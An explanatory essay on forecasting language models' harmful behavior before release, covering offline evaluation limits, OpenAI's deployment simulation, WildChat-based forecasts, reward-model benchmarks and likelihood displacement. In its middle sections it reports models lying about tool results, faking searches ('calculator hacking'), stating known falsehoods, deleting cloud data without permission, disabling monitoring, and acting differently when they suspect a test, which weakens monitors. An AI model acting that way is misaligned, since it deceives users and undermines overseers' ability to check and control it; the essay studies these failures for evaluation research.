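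None of these benchmarks involves language. The closest recent counterpart is Liu and colleagues' test on language-model agents. Most of those agents differed only in how many of their actions were random. Fu and colleagues say that, in their experience, every method works better when one policy is a noisy version of the other, so Liu and colleagues' test may have been fairly easy.

### Which problems carry over to language models

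DPO makes no Bellman updates, and none of its training targets contains the model's own estimate for another response. An error in one estimate therefore cannot spread backward through a chain of estimates the way it did from the robot's ledge. The same is true of an explicit reward model fitted to comparisons of whole responses. In Wang and colleagues' terms, judging a whole response is a one-step problem, so their exponential lower bound does not apply.

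Because of that difference, the most alarming results from robotics are a poor guide to reward models. But the one-step guarantee still assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover those features. If the features do not capture what makes a response harmful, more data of the same kind will not help.

Extrapolation error itself remains. In the original version of the example, the tuned model gave its highest implicit reward to C, which no judge had seen, and further training on the same pair would not reveal the mistake. The mismatch in weighting also remains, because the DPO loss counts each stored pair equally, however rarely the candidate would now give either response. In *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) apply DPO's paired comparisons to robot control and acknowledge that methods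 that learn from pairs of stored trajectories cannot be used to evaluate actions outside the data.

Remedies in offline reinforcement learning fall into three groups: estimating values pessimistically, limiting how far the policy may move, and learning only the value of the policy that produced the data. The drift penalty in RLHF and DPO belongs to the second group. It may keep a model closer to familiar responses, but it does not measure how harmful the remaining unfamiliar ones are. It also measures distance from the reference model, which may not be the model that wrote the stored responses. Learning only the old policy's value is the most reliable option, but it would give a developer the harm rate of the old model rather than the new one.

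A developer can make a pessimistic forecast from harm labels by counting every unjudged response as harmful. For the tuned model, with only A and B judged, this gives an upper limit of 40%, which matches the true rate because C is harmful. If C had been a second polite refusal, the limit would still have been 40%, but the true rate would have been 1%. Almost every long response is new, so the limit for a real model would be close to 100%. To get a useful number, the developer has to assume that similar responses are similarly harmful, and the forecast's accuracy then depends on that assumption.

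Maximization bias depends on how the developer uses the score. If the candidate is fixed before anyone computes the score, independent errors in the estimate are as likely to make it look worse as better. But suppose a developer has ten candidates, each with a true harm rate of 2%, and estimates each rate with an independent standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 1.23%. If the developer releases that model and reports its estimate, the forecast will on average be more than a third too low, even though the estimation method is unbiased. If the candidates shared some of this error, the selection effect would be smaller, but the shared part would shift every estimate in the same direction.

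Tuning is a much larger search than choosing among ten models. RLHF trains the language model to raise the reward model's scores, much as DDPG trains its policy network to raise its value network's estimates. The reward model usually stays fixed during tuning, so its overestimates go uncorrected. Evaluating the finished model with the same reward model would repeat the errors that training exploited. New judgments of the model's responses, collected after the final model is chosen, would remove the selection bias.

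For agents and long conversations, most of the original warning applies again. An agent's actions change what it sees next, and web pages and users respond unpredictably. If a developer uses Bellman updates to learn step-by-step values from logs of these interactions, errors in the values of actions missing from the logs can spread to earlier steps. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust methods both need a learned value function, which may be poor when human ratings come only at the end of a task and the data come from mediocre policies.

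All of these difficulties come from having to evaluate a policy without running it. Foster and colleagues point out that when a fixed policy can be run, the number of trials needed to estimate its value does not depend on how many situations exist. This holds even in the problem where their lower bound shows that stored data is nearly useless. Robotics researchers often cannot run a policy safely outside a simulator. A language-model developer can have the candidate model write as many responses as the budget allows before any user sees one, but the prompts still have to resemble those that users will send.

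## The view that the candidate model should be sampled on realistic prompts

Williams and colleagues reused conversations that people had already had with an earlier model, to get prompts like the ones users will send after release. Their method, deployment simulation, needs no reward model or value function, and OpenAI has used versions of it before several releases. It has predicted some large changes in behavior well, but in its main test it was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

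### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehavior, and use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
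5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

If $X$ is the candidate, $Y$ is the old model and $D_Y$ is the distribution of conversation openings from $Y$'s users, the forecast for category $c$ is

$$\hat r_c(X \to Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_c(x_i, \tilde y_i), \qquad x_i \sim D_Y, \quad \tilde y_i \sim \pi_X(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 if it does not. For the prompt with three responses, 1,000 simulated replies would include about 390 copies of C. A grader that recognizes C as harmful would put the harm rate near 40%, even though no judge saw C during tuning.

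In the simulation, the candidate writes only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, and no user reacts to the candidate's reply. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of real use. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing tool results.

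GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using one grader makes the two rates comparable, but comparing them cannot reveal the grader's mistakes. If GPT-5 missed half of all harmful replies, both measured rates would be half their true values, and the forecast could still look accurate.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, one for each category in each of the last three releases. The correlation between the forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

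The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results below use the second set.

OpenAI's usual safety tests include hard prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in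 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16.

Rates are harder to predict than directions. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
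| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers also converted the hard-prompt scores into estimated rates, using the relationship between scores and real rates for earlier models. The simulation beat these estimates in six of nine categories, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

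### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that every rate will stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, this did about as well as the simulation, which was better in 11 of 20 categories. The simulation had no advantage on the main registered test (p = 0.66), which averaged a score for how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true.

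The 0.91 correlation is less impressive compared with this baseline. For GPT-5.4 alone, the log-scale correlations calculated from the published rates are 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. Some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that preserves this pattern will correlate well with the outcome.

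The registered score gives the most weight to common behaviors, and it went against the simulation only because of one category. GPT-5.4 presented claims as true after indicating in its reasoning that they were not 322 times per 100,000 replies, which was close to GPT-5.2's rate of 268 and far above the forecast of 127. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 by mistake, and with that figure the simulation did better on average, though not significantly (p = 0.20).

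Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where behavior changed. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a developer can't know which categories these are until after release, and selecting them guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor. A better argument for the simulation is that it can predict an increase, which the no-change forecast cannot. The rate of lying about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly.

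The simulation's forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected the behavior to become rarer, but it became three times as common. The no-change forecast was never wrong by more than a factor of 6. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors as large as the 21-fold one limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

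Calculator hacking also provides the only positive test of the third step, the search for new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. The researchers know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. One success with a fairly common behavior is weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer one.

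### Two sources of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users. With $r(5.4)$ as the real rate, the overall error is a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{change in conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{simulated environment}}$$

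The first factor comes from comparing two simulations that differ only in their conversations, and the second from comparing a simulation with reality for the same model and users. The two can partly cancel. If the old conversations raised a rate by 50% and the environment cut it by 50%, the forecast would be only 25% too low.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this.

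This is good news for OpenAI, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and the researchers warn that the result is not evidence about a model with substantially new abilities. Conversations also change while a model is in use. A category's rate typically varied more during one model's release than it differed between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and now think that the most recent ones might have worked better.

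Later releases offer only a partial check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report from April, included simulated rates but called the method "still experimental" and its biases sometimes significant. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with what had happened, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The newer version reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

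For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also switched to forecasting the relative change in a behavior's rate, by comparing simulations of the new and old models on GPT-5.5's conversations. If the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. Judging from the method, it might not cancel for a behavior like calculator hacking, which depends on how a model uses a particular tool.

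### Whether the model recognizes a test

Models are also less likely to identify a prompt as a test when it comes from a real conversation than when it was invented for testing. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

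A model's written reasoning is a more direct sign. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations, and the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of that. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one participant named tool errors and unexpected changes to files as common triggers for such remarks in both real use and simulation. Both triggers are most likely when the model is working as an agent.

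### Agents and simulated tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files, websites or databases that have changed since the original conversation. A developer also cannot give an untested model access to the live systems, because the model could delete data or leak secrets during the evaluation. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

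They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and the judge against each other. In two later system cards, the figure was about 42%.

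Prompts that look realistic to a judge may not give accurate rates of behavior, but there is some evidence on accuracy too. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI simulated its use as a coding agent inside the company. The simulation showed more severe misbehavior than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring. Monitoring of real internal use then found increases of similar size. The forecast was easier because part of the stored work used in the simulation came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6.

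The results for the next major model are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. Astra may therefore have behaved better because it suspected a test. The gap did not shrink when every task in which either model voiced this suspicion was excluded. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, though the exclusion could not account for suspicions that the models did not write down.

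The monitors also rely partly on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehavior, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than that of earlier models. So flags may have dropped partly because the monitors missed more misbehavior. Comparing the forecast with monitoring after release would not show whether this happened if both used the same monitors.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

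Outside evaluators have no access to a developer's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main paper, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

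The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of about 3 or less. This is better than one might expect from conversations that are two to three years old. About two thirds of them have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. Calculator hacking did not exist when people wrote these prompts, but the prompts still elicited it from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate.

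Recent private conversations still gave better forecasts than WildChat. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covers only the three newer models, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own data and 2.44 with WildChat. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either, so both publications repeated the WildChat test with the reasoning hidden from the grader. They give different figures for the misaligned behaviors:

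| | Average error with reasoning | Average error without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models, o3 and GPT-5. Hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, and in the three-model version the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was larger in some categories, such as concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

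WildChat worked far less well for agent-related behaviors. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as the averages in the table, because the group includes six of the eight misaligned behaviors and would have pushed the average far above 4. Sheahan and Carroll call the figure "raw," so a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat may dominate it. A separate statistical test also found significantly larger errors for the six categories, so the weakness is real even if its size is uncertain. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and even the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agent tasks are less common than in coding products.

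Because anyone can use WildChat, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 of its prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. Ranking those models by flagged replies gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They are unsure why. Behavior in ordinary chats may be related to dangerous behavior, or both scores may mostly measure common faults such as made-up facts. Neither ranking has been checked against real use at the other companies.

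### Covering prompts instead of responses

The approaches based on stored responses all have trouble with responses missing from the data. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by having the candidate write its own responses, so each response appears in the sample about as often as the candidate gives it.

The difficulty moves to the prompts. If $D$ is the distribution of conversation openings after release, the true harm rate is

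$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_Y}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D_Y(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]\right]$$

provided that every opening in $D$ could also have occurred in $D_Y$. This is importance weighting again, but the ratio now concerns what users write and not what the model writes. Deployment simulation in effect sets it to 1. Between two similar chat models this seems to be a reasonable approximation, judging by the 2.5-fold limit on the error from changed conversations.

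A new product feature could make old conversations a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations of the old kind. It is then released with a feature that accounts for 1% of conversations, and it misbehaves in 2% of those. The feature adds 20 cases per 100,000, which roughly triples the overall rate. A simulation on old conversations would still forecast 10, however large the sample. A larger sample does help with rare failures on familiar prompts, although OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

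The direct method, the doubly robust estimator and OTROPE also sample the candidate, so they differ from deployment simulation mainly in how they judge the responses. They depend on human labels for the old model's responses, while deployment simulation uses a language model with written grading instructions, and its developers have validated this grader separately.

A developer could combine the two by having people label a random sample of the simulated replies and applying prediction-powered inference. This would correct the grader's average error on old conversations but would not account for prompts users have not yet written.

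## Does a correct ranking show what the model will do?

Counting a candidate's harmful replies takes realistic prompts, a grader and a lot of computation. Accuracy on preference pairs, the standard way to evaluate a reward model, is much easier to measure because the pairs already exist. If that accuracy also predicted behavior, a developer could sample far fewer replies.

A correct ranking may not show what the model will do. In the example with three responses, the tuned model ranks the refusal A above the harmful answer B, as the judge did, but its harm rate fell only from 0.50 to 0.40 because the unjudged harmful answer C became more likely. A model that ranks A and B just as accurately could be more harmful than the reference model. Suppose tuning had produced probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.69 for C. A would have lost 40% of its probability and B 97%, so the implicit reward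 would still rank A above B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.05, but the harm rate would rise to 0.70.

### What a perfect ranking guarantees

One might reply that a single pair is too little data, and that a model which ranked every safe response above every harmful one would behave safely. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved a theorem that bears on this. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every right response to a prompt scores at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong one. A verifier is 100% accurate on any set of pairs that each contain a right and a wrong response. Let $G(x)$ be the set of right responses to prompt $x$. The theorem states that a model's implicit reward can be a verifier even if

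$$\pi(G(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G(x) \mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

A model's implicit rewards can rank every right response above every wrong one even if the model almost never produces a right one. If we multiply the reference model's probability of each right response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the wrong ones alone, and rescale everything to sum to 1, every right response gets an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every wrong one. Rescaling only lowers probabilities, so the total probability of right responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. When $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model produces a right response once in a billion attempts, the new model produces one less than three times in a billion.

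A margin of 1 with the same $\beta$ allows a 22,000-fold increase, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the margin.

By the same algebra, a perfect ranking guarantees some improvement over the reference model. If the probability of every safe response relative to every harmful one rises by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, the odds of a safe response must rise by at least that factor too. This rules out the increase to 70%, but the guaranteed improvement can be small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of $\delta = 0.01$, the harm rate on the example prompt would only have to fall from 50% to 47.5%. The guarantee also requires the ranking to be correct for every pair of safe and harmful responses, and no dataset contains every pair. Because the guarantee is relative to the reference model, a developer who doesn't know that model's harm rate can't use it to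 predict the trained model's harm rate.

Implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, and some researchers suspected that this was because implicit models also have to learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this idea using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Each prompt described a network with such a route. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

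The researchers trained the small model Pythia-1B on these pairs, separately as an implicit and an explicit reward model. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, averaged over three runs. When the implicit model wrote its own answers, it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to a reliance on the exact words of a response rather than to the need to generate.

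On the Hamiltonian cycle task, ranking accuracy was 99.3% but the success rate was zero, so we can't predict how often a model will do something from its ranking accuracy alone. This is an extreme case, because the reference model almost never finds a Hamiltonian cycle, whereas most chat models can already write a refusal, so the result doesn't suggest that a model with accurate safety rankings would never refuse.

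### Training on refusals can produce fewer refusals

The invented model with a 70% harm rate has a real counterpart. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as training reduces the preference loss. Several groups had already observed this and attributed it to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, or, in the case of Rafailov and colleagues (2024), earlier training on the preferred responses.

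Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred response was one word and the rejected response was another. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
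|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |

In the last row, the probability went to versions of "yes" with different spacing or capitals, so the displacement was harmless. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words the preference gave no reason to favor.

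The explanation lies in how a model scores words. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers, and the word's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a preference pushes the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The score of any word $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$w_z \cdot (w_{+} - w_{-})$$

Suppose each word's vector had two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (−0.2, −1). If only the state moves, the score of "Never" changes by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" rises. Similar pairs are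 riskier because the meaning the two words share largely cancels out of the difference.

For longer responses, similarity between the model's internal states also matters. If $H_{+}$ and $H_{-}$ are the sums of those states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the risk score that the paper proposes is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_{+}, H_{-} \rangle - \lVert H_{+} \rVert^2$$

To test the score, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 preference pairs, each set with a different score. Training on low-scoring sets made the preferred responses more probable, while training on high-scoring sets made them less probable, with larger drops at higher scores. The amount of difference between the two texts in a pair did not predict displacement.

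The safety experiment used two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

DPO training intended only to make Gemma and Llama refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often, even though the loss went down throughout. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

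Three remedies worked. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted risk scores raised refusal rates, as did keeping up to 15%, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on human-labeled pairs from a more varied set of models also avoided the problem. Razin and colleagues note that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

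A developer can check with little compute whether the preferred responses have lost probability, and a large loss would be a useful warning. But the check doesn't show whether the probability moved to other refusals or to harmful answers. The researchers found it difficult to describe in general which responses gain probability, but a developer can see this directly by sampling the model.

### Reward-model benchmarks as predictors

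Explicit reward models allow a broader test, because researchers can measure many of them on the same pairs and then see how each one affects a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. The paper compares reward models' scores on this benchmark with two kinds of outcome.

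In best-of-16 selection, a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. None of the tasks measured safety, but this is strong evidence that reward models that rank pairs more accurately also pick better responses.

The second outcome was the result of RLHF with PPO, a standard algorithm. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had an average score of 54.1 before RLHF, with 17 different reward models. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

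| Reward model | Benchmark score | After best-of-16 | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family, best score in its group | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, middling score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different family, highest score of all | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score did predict a bad RLHF result, but above about 50, reward models from the same family as the language model all gave nearly the same result. The highest-scoring reward model was the best at selection but barely improved the model it trained. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's different base model, and they found a smaller drop in performance when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between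 benchmark score and RLHF result is about −0.7 in the published figures. That correlation depends heavily on how many mismatched reward models the researchers included, but it is still a reason not to choose by score alone. Four other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reported that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse RLHF results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but that a reward model's susceptibility to tricks such as longer answers mattered more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests the preferences of individual users, reports a higher correlation with both selection and RLHF than other benchmarks. Better test pairs may therefore make ranking scores somewhat more predictive of what the model will do.

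A correct ranking doesn't show how quickly RLHF will change a language model, because ranking accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that RLHF is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

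They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another reward model as the source of "true" rewards. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy was 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the few reward models included one that the researchers had built to be perfectly accurate with low variance. They also found that accuracy matters more in longer training, where inaccurate reward models eventually stop helping or make the model worse.

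*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect. An 8-billion-parameter judge with high accuracy on a fixed test set gave almost the same reward to every response in each of eight sampled groups, which left the training algorithm little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores, and training with it produced the best model in the comparison.

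Some errors matter more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed that an inflated score has little effect on training if the language model is very unlikely to write the response, or if the score is still below the model's current average. In the running example, an error about C matters because the reference model already gives C 20% of the time. They also tested a version of accuracy that ignores some harmless errors, using 13 reward models and four language models. This version usually predicted the gain from RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative.

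A reward model can also choose the right response for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. They scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and were equally close on two other benchmarks. A language model trained with the first kept improving, but one trained with the second collapsed, even though its reward rose steadily. The second reward model had given poor reasons for 37% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20% for the first. In one of the paper's examples, a judge correctly chooses a comforting reply over a cold one, but only because the comforting reply uses bullet points. Training with such a judge can increase the use of bullet points without making replies more comforting. The evidence about the quality of the reasons is weaker than the evidence about the training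 outcomes, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the reward models' reasons against them.

Rising reward during training is no more reliable a guide to what the model will do. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the model's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The paper does not identify the cause or claim that people would have seen the same decline.

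Most of these experiments measured general quality, so applying their results to harm is an inference. They also compared reward models by how well each one trains a language model, whereas a forecast is about one finished candidate model. But if accuracy on pairs can't predict broad changes in quality, there is little reason to expect it to predict the rate of a rare kind of harm.

### Value functions trained to predict outcomes

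Researchers can train a separate value function instead of reading values from a model's probabilities. This function predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards given to complete responses. It learns to estimate the value under the policy that wrote those responses, which is closer to what we need for forecasting than the value under an optimal policy.

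Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that a value prediction depends on both what earns a reward and what the policy will do next. A ranking of finished responses gives information only about what earns a reward. They show the value function other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, so that it can account for both.

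They tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that attempted each problem 32 times. To find the true values, they stopped 16 attempts at nine points each and had the model finish the attempt eight times from every point. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions, which range from 0 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success).

| Part of the response | Sees only the problem and the response so far | Also sees other attempts and their rewards |
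|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, so in the middle of a response the ordinary value function was worse than a constant guess. Including the other attempts as input cut the error by more than half everywhere. It also helped more in training than including the correct answer, which supports the view that information about how the policy usually behaves matters as well as information about what counts as success. Returns diminished, however, with each doubling of the number of attempts reducing the prediction loss by about 10%.

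Manvi and colleagues trained the model using only changes in predicted value. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 9.5% to 29.3% with the better predictions, and to 11.5% with the ordinary value function.

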